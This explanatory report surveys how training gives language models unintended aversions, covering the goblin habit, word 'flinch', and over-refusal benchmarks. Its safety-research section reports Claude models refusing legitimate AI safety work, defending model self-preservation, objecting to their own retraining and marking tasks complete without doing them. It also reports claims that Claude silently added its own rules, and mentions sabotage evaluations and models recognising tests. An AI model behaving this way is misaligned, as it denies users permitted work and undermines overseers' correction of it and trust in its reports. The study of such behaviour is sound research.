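# Detecting Unintended Aversions and Taboos in Trained AI Models

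## What counts as an unintended aversion and where in training it can arise

A language model is a program that produces text, and it gets nearly all of its behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers train chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. The same training can make a model tend to avoid things that no developer meant it to avoid.

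Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, further trained a small model to decline harmful requests. It then refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school maths problems, up from none. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between work tasks from different industries, and real estate ranked last. In late 2024 ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", and Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that the request produced an error message and ended the chat.

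An aversion is a stable tendency to avoid, refuse or rank low some kind of content or task. A taboo is an aversion so strong that the model will not mention or do the thing in ordinary use. Either is unintended if the developer's published rules do not call for it or imply it. Both terms describe only behaviour. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in the same way and take no position on whether models experience anything.

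### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. Nobody selects attitudes at this stage, but people complain about dull work, write with distaste about some subjects and avoid others, and a model that predicts their writing well will pick up those patterns. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect the models to reason with human concepts by default because they are trained on human text. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid longer versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, more than longer versions of creative ones. Pretraining is a plausible source of that aversion, but they could not check because they had no versions of the models from before the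 later training stages.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example typically pairs a request with a good answer, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, often takes this form, with refusals as the good answers. But a training step on one prompt also changes the model's responses to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures how similar two prompts are for the model at a given step. The more similar they are, the more training on one changes the response to the other. Throughout safety training, harmful prompts scored as highly similar to harmless prompts that only look harmful, and the resulting models rejected more than 20% of those harmless prompts.

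A few dozen training examples can teach a simple learner an unintended aversion. Suppose the phrase "step by step" occurs in 42 prompts of a safety training set, where 40 ask for help with a crime and are refused, and 2 are harmless and are answered. A learner that only counts cues estimates the chance of a refusal, given the phrase, as 40 / (40 + 2), or about 95%. It will then refuse about 95% of all prompts containing "step by step", including requests for recipes and homework help.

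The phrase has a spurious correlation with refusal, meaning that the two are linked in the training data but not in the world. Relying on this link barely lowers a model's accuracy in training. A model that judges by intent gets all 42 prompts right, and a model that refuses whenever the phrase appears gets 40 right, so only two examples favour the better rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then go wrong in situations that differ from training. More data helps the counting learner only if the data contain the phrase. Another 38 answered prompts with "step by step" would bring its estimated chance of refusal down to 50%, and 358 would bring it to 10%. Ten thousand answered prompts without the phrase would leave it at 95%.

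Real models weigh many cues at once, so the arithmetic is greatly simplified. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) expresses the same idea more generally by writing the signals in a prompt x as a sum, φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), where φ_sem represents what the person wants and φ_surf represents surface wording. Refusals in safety datasets often begin with the same stock sentence, and repetition can tie that sentence to φ_surf. The sum is a conceptual aid, and the paper does not claim that a network stores the two parts separately. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that have come to cause refusals.

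Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The reward model is itself trained, usually on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and it can have unnoticed biases. In a standard version, which Xue and colleagues give for one of their experiments, training maximises the model's average reward minus β times its divergence from the model it started as. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The optimal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

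Because of that exponential, a small penalty can produce a strong aversion. Suppose the reward model scores answers 0.3 points lower when they contain some harmless word, and β is 0.1 (again, invented numbers). The odds of the word appearing fall by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. A word that used to appear in half of all answers would now appear in about one in 21. With a penalty of 0.6, it would appear in about one in 400, which a user would find hard to distinguish from a taboo. In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, but it still pushes the model in this direction, even if people only mildly disliked the word.

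Rewards may also have produced a subtler kind of avoidance. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They suggest that rewards for pleasing users are the cause. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiment measured finished models, so it could not isolate the effect of rewards.

An unintended aversion can arise even from a rule the developer chose. Askell and colleagues imagine teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, including in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. They warn that the model could generalise from this rule to a broader trait of protecting itself at the user's expense. That trait could also make it avoidant in conversations unrelated to emotions.

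Finally, developers reuse model outputs to train the same model or its successor. If the older model avoids a topic, its answers contain refusals or gaps, and the newer model learns from those. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents this kind of loop for a habit of mentioning goblins, which began with a reward signal and appeared in the fine-tuning data of a later model.

The most direct way to tell which training stage caused an aversion is to compare the same model before and after a stage. The maths result from Xue and colleagues comes from such a comparison, so it can be attributed fairly confidently to safety training, at least for that model and mix of data. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most aversions in commercial models because they have only the finished product.

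### Four tests

Four conditions help distinguish an unintended aversion from the many behaviours that only look like one: the developer's published rules do not call for the behaviour, it persists when the prompt is reworded, it is not due to a lack of skill, and it does not come from a separate filter outside the model.

One way to tell whether an aversion is unintended is to check it against the developer's published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI hopes it will help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first counts as a violation. When OpenAI announced an updated version, it said one section was intended to cover all the reasons its models should refuse. If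 it does, a refusal on any other ground is unintended. Anthropic's document is harder to use in this way because Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgement to fixed rules. But they write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially “safe”", so a needless refusal goes against their intentions too.

Models depart from their developers' rules quite often and for many reasons, so a departure shows that a behavior is unintended but not that it is an aversion. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against such rules. The most compliant, an Anthropic model, averaged 84%, and an OpenAI model averaged 79%. The rules also change. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI may change either the model or the Spec. If it changes the Spec, the behavior no longer counts as unintended.

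Rewording a request can show whether a refusal reflects a stable tendency or an accident of one prompt. Xue and colleagues had another model turn many harmful requests into harmless ones, such as changing a request about breaking into a filing cabinet into one about opening it legally. They then loosened the wording in steps. After one version of safety training, the model they tested refused 71% of the harmless requests and 45% of the loosest rewordings, which had dropped some of the original objects and actions. Before training, it had refused under 4% of either. This suggests a disposition broader than a reaction to exact wording. But if an aversion is to a single word, a paraphrase without that word will make the refusal vanish, and the tester may wrongly conclude that there was no aversion. It seems best to vary the rest of the request first, keeping the suspected cue fixed, and then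 vary the cue itself.

A lack of skill can look like avoidance from the outside. When ChatGPT failed to output "David Mayer", a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* suspected a "glitch token", a string that a model handles badly. A model that cannot reproduce a string is not avoiding it. Models might likewise rank the real estate tasks low because they do them poorly. To find out, researchers would need to assign the tasks without offering a choice and grade the work. Wang and colleagues stopped each answer to a workplace task after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they had little finished work to grade.

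The fourth condition excludes the David Mayer case. The model is only one component of a commercial chatbot's software. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name*, OpenAI said that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection. The block seems to have been unintended, but by OpenAI's explanation it came from the tool rather than from a disposition of the model. When someone asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write the name, it replied that it wasn't sure.

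Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a larger example. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’*, described users complaining that it turned away biology questions simple enough for a third-grader's homework. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort requests, blocked the queries and passed the user to a less capable model. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these switches. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5 and that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Outside testers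 who read only the answers would have attributed another model's behaviour to Fable 5. Researchers can avoid this problem by running downloadable models on their own machines, but this excludes many of the most widely used systems.

### Harm aversion, censorship and unintended likings

Developers intend some aversions. Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to avoid questions with a high risk of harm, and they connect this with the aims of training. Other aversions are only partly intended. Anthropic's biology classifier had a deliberate safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless, so the company intended the margin but regretted many of the blocks within it. A developer could make the same trade-off when training the model itself, and refusing a harmless request within such a margin would be a poor example of an unintended aversion.

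Deliberate censorship is different because somebody has decided that the system should not discuss a subject, though they may not have said so. Readers of the published rules cannot tell it from an accident, since neither an undisclosed instruction nor a training fluke appears there. After OpenAI fixed the David Mayer error, ChatGPT still broke down on several other names. A spokesperson said only that the product may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and declined to discuss individual cases. An outside observer can show that the blocks exist, but would need evidence from inside the company to show whether anyone chose each one.

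Training can also produce the opposite, an unintended liking, as with the goblins. Likings are probably easier to find than aversions because an overused word is visible in the answers. OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin" once employees and users had noticed the excess. An aversion shows up as something missing from the answers, which leaves investigators without an obvious word to search for.

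### Searching without an answer key

OpenAI has a set of tests that attempts to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. This is a sensible way to check known intentions, but it is unlikely to reveal an aversion to real estate, because tests built from a specification cover only what its writers thought of. Developers also can't count on the usual warning signs. OpenAI remarks that no failing test or jump in a training metric revealed the goblin behavior.

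A broader search that finds no taboo is also weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a model has a taboo on one harmless topic in 10,000, and a tester tries 1,000 of those topics at random. The tester has about a 90% chance of missing the taboo. If the model also refuses 1% of harmless prompts by chance, the tester will see about ten chance refusals, perhaps with a real one among them. Repeating and rewording the prompts can rule out the chance refusals, but it can't reveal a taboo on a topic the tester never tried.

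A positive finding can also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues note that most of the choices in their tests have no obvious right answer, which they count as an advantage because a model that suspects a test cannot easily work out what the testers hope to see. But this also leaves no standard for judging the finding, since no developer has published a view on how much a model should like real estate. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may be responding to some other feature of the tasks that happens to go with the industry label, in which case the tendency would be real but "an aversion to real estate" would be the wrong name for it.

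## Cases found in models already in use

The most fully explained unintended disposition in a commercial AI product is the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins. OpenAI could trace it through rewards, training data and customer traffic. This tendency is a liking, but the same mechanism could just as well produce an aversion. Most reports of actual avoidance come from people outside the companies, who had much less information.

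### The goblin habit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had happened to notice them a few times and asked colleagues to add them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming, and the habit continued.

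A few months later, staff and users saw the creatures even more often with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses written under "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, which came with an instruction to be playful and to treat the world as strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

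The instruction alone might explain much of that, since a request for playfulness invites odd metaphors, so OpenAI also looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in subject matter, but it does not quite show that the words themselves caused the higher scores, because the answers containing them may also have been more playful in other ways.

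Neither finding explains why the model also mentioned goblins to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, and tracked mentions both with and without the instruction during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, so if they tripled with the instruction, they also roughly tripled without it, from a much lower base. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test this more directly, but the parallel rise is hard to explain otherwise.

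OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as fine-tuning examples.
5. The model becomes still more inclined to produce the word.

The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

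OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

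That last repair imposed a deliberate taboo on a model that had accidentally acquired a liking for goblins. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin-suppressing lines, so any user can lift the taboo. Someone who tested Codex with its default instructions might well conclude that GPT-5.5 avoids goblins, when its training had taught it the opposite. A standing instruction can mislead an outside tester in the same way as the filters behind the David Mayer case.

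Changing only the sign of the reward would make the same loop produce an aversion. Suppose a reward meant to encourage a professional tone happened to score answers lower when they mentioned death. The model would mention death less, and the next model would learn the gap from its answers. Even if the reward applied only to a "Professional" personality, the goblin case suggests that the avoidance could spread to answers outside that personality. It would probably go unnoticed, because few people would remark on a word falling from 11 answers in 1,000 to 4, even though a rise from 4 to 11 (175%) can become a running joke.

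### Charged words that models underuse

Measuring how much a model avoids a word requires an estimate of how often the word should appear. The website Morgin.ai published an attempt at this in April 2026. The project began as a way to win bets by predicting which words Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, would say at briefings. Its makers fine-tuned an "uncensored" model, one altered so that it no longer refuses requests, to imitate her. According to llmmadness, in *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, no amount of fine-tuning got the model to say the charged words she had used on camera, and it kept choosing milder ones.

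They called the effect "the flinch" and measured it in seven pretrained models from five labs. According to the code's description on GitHub, the method uses sentences in which a charged word is the obvious next word, and measures how much less probability a model gives that word than a model trained on openly available text does. For a word w after a context c, the flinch can be written as the ratio p_open(w | c) / p_filtered(w | c), where p_open comes from the model trained on openly available text and p_filtered comes from a model whose developer filtered its training text for safety. A ratio of 1 means no flinch.

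Word frequencies in the training text could produce such a ratio even if training never penalized the word. Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in an open collection, and a charged word follows it 200 times. A model that predicts this text well will give the word a probability of 20%. If a developer removes three quarters of the passages containing the word, it follows the phrase 50 times out of 850, and a model that predicts the filtered text well will give it about 6%. The benchmark would record a flinch of more than threefold, even though both models fit their training text equally well.

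A commenter raised essentially this objection in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. A model trained on little hate speech or smut cannot be expected to write it at the usual rate just because it has stopped refusing. The comparison across labs cannot settle the objection because the models differ in their training text. The failed fine-tuning is some evidence against it, because examples of Leavitt's speech would have supplied some of the missing words. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of her speech the examples contained and how far the probabilities moved.

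Even if filtering is the whole explanation, the result may still be an unintended aversion in the behavioural sense. A developer who only meant to remove abuse from the data probably did not mean to make "deportation" less likely in a sentence about immigration. But the developer would then need to fix the problem by changing the choice of text, and looking for a faulty reward would not help.

Other commenters found problems with the baseline. One wanted a control group of words that no model has any reason to avoid, such as "sausage" and "cauliflower". If those also scored above zero, the benchmark would be detecting general differences between the models. Another asked what probability a word "deserves on pure fluency grounds", as the article puts it. In the test sentence "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", the charged word is "deportation". A model that predicts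 text from left to right has to predict the missing word from only the first four words, and "financial" is a good continuation of those. A third commenter gave the whole sentence to Claude Opus 4.7, which filled the gap with "eviction" and added that "deportation" could also fit.

These gaps are serious, so the flinch is a promising way to look for aversions but not yet an established one. A commenter noticed that Google's Gemma models showed a larger flinch for anti-European terms than for anti-Chinese or anti-American ones, which seems worth following up because a developer is unlikely to have planned it. Word rarity might explain this result too. A convincing test would compare models trained on the same text and use control words matched for frequency.

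### Refusals of safety research

Several reports describe models that decline to help with AI safety research. The simplest is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*. Its author was building a harmless counterpart to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. The author gave each model a harmful request with its context and asked it to rewrite the request as a safe one of the same length and technical level. The same 100 items were run three times on four models from 2024 and 2025. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave degraded or partial answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

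The task's result was harmless, but the prompt still contained a harmful request, and the models may have been reacting to that. The added phrase could then have turned a borderline case into a refusal. People who try to trick models often claim to be doing research, so safety training may have tied the phrase to refusal, which would make it a refusal trigger in the sense Xue and colleagues use. This experiment can't show whether the words "AI safety" matter or whether any stated purpose would have had the same effect. Repeating it with "for a cookery class" would help separate the two explanations. The three runs also add less evidence than they seem to, because they reuse the same 100 items.

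Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across similar refusals while testing whether models would secretly sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they put four models in the simulated role of a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less.

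The design gives some evidence about the cause because the researchers varied parts of each scenario separately. The purpose of the research mattered most. The two models refused far more often when the aim was, for example, to reduce a model's self-preservation or to stop models from reporting wrongdoing that had not happened than when it was to improve mathematical performance. Whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model made no overall difference. This counts against the idea that the models were simply protecting themselves, though an assistant might expect the other model to replace it.

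The models gave several reasons for refusing. Sometimes they described a model's self-preservation as valid and worth keeping. They also objected to helping train themselves, or to making changes that would directly affect production models, and asked for human oversight. A developer might welcome some caution about changing production models, so not all of these refusals are clearly unintended. The stated reasons are also model output, and may not reflect what caused the refusals.

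In some settings, the refusals were also fairly easy to overcome. When the two models worked without a user, they often marked a task as complete without attempting it. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it. In the preview of Opus 4.5, written reasoning slightly reduced refusals, and the researchers saw cases where the model considered refusing and then decided it was overthinking.

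The refusal rates are weak evidence of how often the models refuse in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues chose the safety topics because earlier versions of the models had behaved unusually on them. They also told the model playing the user to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made innocent tasks sound worse. For example, it changed a task about improving mathematical performance into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving pedagogical advice. Without that instruction, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the preview of Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

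Two refusals in the institute's own work are more informative, although two is a small number. In the first, a researcher using a chat window asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text that described the test scenarios. The model declined to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities, although the task was only to format strings. In the second, a researcher was using Anthropic's coding tool to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, and the preview of Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

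The tendency seems to have faded in later models. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported near-zero refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 and a preview of Claude Mythos across a suite of 297 scenarios, which the institute calls an improvement. The results are not strictly comparable with those of the earlier round, because the institute had changed the suite. All the models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to, and a model that recognises a test may refuse less in it than it would elsewhere. The result may not hold for models released since then. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

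### User complaints in 2026

Users often complained in 2026 about models' refusals and reluctance, mostly Claude's. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes planning a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help, even after Grush explained repeatedly that the story was fiction. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, the model helped without objection.

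One refusal in two attempts is compatible with an underlying refusal rate anywhere from about 1% to about 99%, at 95% confidence. Grush deserves credit for trying twice, since most complaints rest on one attempt. The article also includes a reader poll with 168 votes, in which 36% said Claude had become too preachy and 39% reported no problems. People who have had trouble with a product are more likely to open an article about its decline, so the poll isn't a reliable measure of what Claude's users in general think.

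Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards after a dispute with the US government. Users cannot check this, and refusals can change while the model stays the same, as they did when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic's reports treat the model and its classifiers separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found that the model rarely refused harmless requests, while the company was still working to reduce false alarms from the classifiers around it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warned that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses.

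In November 2026 the complaints turned to sabotage. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) collected claims that Claude was undermining its users' work, especially on machine learning. The founder of a dating platform wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had spoiled a feature for estimating IQ. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when people use the model, but said it had limited some AI research skills in Claude Fable 5.2 during training. Some of the wider complaints looked to him like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

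If this is right, self-made rules can cause avoidance that single-question tests will miss. Such a rule may last only as long as the task, but the tendency to make them could be stable. Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review and remove its own rules. This would also be a useful test, because if the avoidance stops once a rule is removed, the rule was probably the cause.

Users had some reason to suspect a deliberate policy. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the documentation that safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on certain tasks without the user being told. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" after an outcry from AI researchers. Poor work on a machine learning task could therefore come from a hidden safeguard, a skill limited in training, a rule the model made up, an aversion or an ordinary mistake, and these can look identical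 to the user.

Complaints are still useful as leads. After an AI agent refused to obey a colleague, simeon_c (2026) proposed in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that"* that training against misuse makes models behave badly around anything near a forbidden subject. The post suggests testing this conjecture with a series of prompts, ordered from close to cybersecurity to obviously unrelated, and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The same series could measure refusals. The post also suggests running it with stricter and looser content filters, which would help separate the model's tendencies from the filter's effects. Outsiders could run the prompts, but they would need a developer's help to vary the filters on a commercial model.

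### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that training can produce a disposition nobody intended. Investigators with access to the rewards and training data, as OpenAI had, can also explain much of how it arose. But even a good case is weak evidence of how common such dispositions are. If a million people each make ten harmless requests and a model refuses one request in 100,000, it will wrongly refuse about 100. Those refusals could fill a forum thread with angry complaints even though the fault is very rare. A much more common aversion might produce no complaints if the model quietly picks another word or does a slightly worse job. To estimate a rate, testers have to choose the requests before they know which ones the model will refuse, and count the answers as well as the refusals.

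## Tests that count refusals of harmless requests

An over-refusal test is a fixed list of harmless requests that a model might wrongly decline. Testers give each request to the model, mark each answer as a refusal or not, and report the share of refusals.

### XSTest and the words that set models off

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, harmless meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech, such as killing time. Others have a harmless target, such as a fish to be gutted, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The remaining types cover definitions, historical events, absurd questions about discrimination, and private details of public institutions and fictional characters.

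A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions, so the test also includes 200 unsafe ones that a model should refuse. Each changes a safe question as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person. Mistral 7B, a small open model, refused almost none of the safe questions and would have looked like the best model in the study on those alone, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

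Meta's Llama 2 had the opposite problem. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's first message), it fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions that were harmless because of their setting, fully refusing 24 of 25 and partly refusing the other. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%, so the prompt caused much of the excess refusal. Meta's researchers dropped it after this and other criticism. But the model still refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers, saying that strategies for "beating someone" were not appropriate.

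Röttger and colleagues call the cause "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words or phrases. The answers suggest that the model often understood the question but gave more weight to the alarming word. Asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. It also refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, though its refusal mentioned video games.

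This diagnosis is plausible, but the paired questions don't quite establish it. They keep the alarming word and change the harm, which tests whether a model can tell the two cases apart. Showing that the word causes the refusal would require making the same request without it, for instance by asking how to "stop" a Python process. GPT-4's results also fit the diagnosis less well. It fully refused only 6.4% of the safe questions, and most of those refusals were to questions about private details of fictional characters, of which it refused 13 of 25. That looks more like an aversion to a kind of request than to a word.

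The breakdown by type is imprecise because each type has only 25 questions. A single answer moves the rate by four percentage points. Even if the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details were a random sample of such questions, 13 refusals would be compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 72%.

### OR-Bench and machine-written prompts

OR-Bench followed in 2024 with far more prompts, about 80,000, which language models wrote and checked. My Weird Prompts' *When Your AI Says No to Everything* describes the process. A model wrote toxic requests, and each was rewritten as five safe but borderline versions. Three other models then classified the versions as safe or unsafe. Their combined classifications were 93% accurate, compared with 94% for human experts. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the final set, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%.

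Generating prompts automatically makes a test large enough to measure small differences, but it also lets some harmful prompts into the safe set. If 1% of the 80,000 prompts were harmful, a model that correctly refused only those 800 would still have a refusal rate of 1%. This hardly matters for a model that refuses 73%, but if a model refuses less than 1%, most of its apparent errors could be correct refusals of harmful prompts.

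OR-Bench also found that models which refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. My Weird Prompts concludes that there is "no free lunch", but a correlation across one generation of models cannot show that later models must also refuse more safe prompts in order to refuse more toxic ones. Recent results suggest that newer models can refuse toxic prompts while refusing far fewer safe ones.

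### Rates in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The company tested the model with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including English, French, Hindi and Korean. It ran the requests without a system prompt, as a programmer might use the model, and again with the instructions used on claude.ai, its chat website. It also ran harmful requests in the same areas and counted the answers that did not help with the harm.

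| Model | Harmless requests refused: no system prompt | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

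There is still a trade-off within each model, since adding the claude.ai instructions made all four safer on harmful requests but also made them refuse more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, the instructions led to about 49 more safe responses per 1,000 harmful requests and between three and four more refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. The trade-off is much less clear between models. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 handled harmful requests best of the four and refused almost no harmless ones.

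The 73% for Claude 2.1 and the under 2% for these models come from different prompts, and OR-Bench chose its prompts to be borderline. Models have very probably improved, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure by how much. Anthropic also revises its own test between releases, so the same model can have different scores in different cards. The figures are already for an older model, since Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

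OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors both at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones, and plots safety against helpfulness in a chart. It also reports that the model is less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats, which a simple count of refusals would miss. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. If it chose the harmless requests in the same way, newer models would tend to look better partly because the test consists of older models' failures.

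Both companies ran these tests without the separate classifiers that screen requests in their products. That is the right way to study a model's own dispositions, but users can have a very different experience. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test. When the firm Artificial Analysis ran its own benchmark tasks on the full product, about 8% of them, mostly science questions, went to a weaker model instead, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Another testing firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that over 95% of sessions in everyday use are unaffected.

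### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The easiest way to score answers is to search them for stock phrases such as "I can't", but this works only for some models. Röttger and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals had the same short wording, while other models' refusals were often long and varied, so they read every answer themselves. One answer they counted as a full refusal suggested decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, which a phrase search could easily miss. A search could also wrongly count "I can't recommend this recipe enough" as a refusal.

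A judge model reads both the request and the answer, so it can handle such cases better, but it still needs a rule for answers that fall between refusing and helping. XSTest has a separate category for partial refusals, which made up more than a third of Llama 2's failures with the original system prompt. XSTest also counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate, so a model that avoided a subject by answering badly would pass.

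Even careful human readers disagree often enough that it would obscure over-refusal rates as low as those of modern models. Two of the XSTest authors read each answer and disagreed on between 1.6% and 6.2% of them, depending on the model, then settled these cases by discussion. The highest over-refusal rate in Anthropic's table is 1.54%, which is below the bottom of that range.

High agreement can also be due to chance when refusals are rare. If two judges each label a random 1% of answers as refusals without reading them, they will agree about 98% of the time, because both nearly always say "not a refusal". Researchers correct for this with kappa, κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about zero for these two judges. For the XSTest readers, it was between 0.89 and 0.97.

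A small rate of false alarms can dominate the result. If a model truly refuses a share r of requests, and a judge catches a share s of the refusals and wrongly flags a share f of the other answers, the reported rate will be

r·s + (1 − r)·f.

If a model refuses 0.1% of requests, and the judge catches 95% of refusals but wrongly flags 0.3% of good answers, the reported refusal rate will be about 0.39%, nearly four times the true rate. Fable 5.1's score of 0% without a system prompt suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, but the judge could still have missed evasive answers.

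### A refusal cascade that came from the test

The way testers deliver prompts can also make a model appear to have an aversion that it does not have. Gupta's *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* mainly examines the opposite fault, answering when a model should ask for clarification or decline. Gupta gave four models 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts, each under two system prompts. Fixed rules sorted the 3,200 answers into nine categories, which separated refusals that ended the exchange from refusals that asked for clarification.

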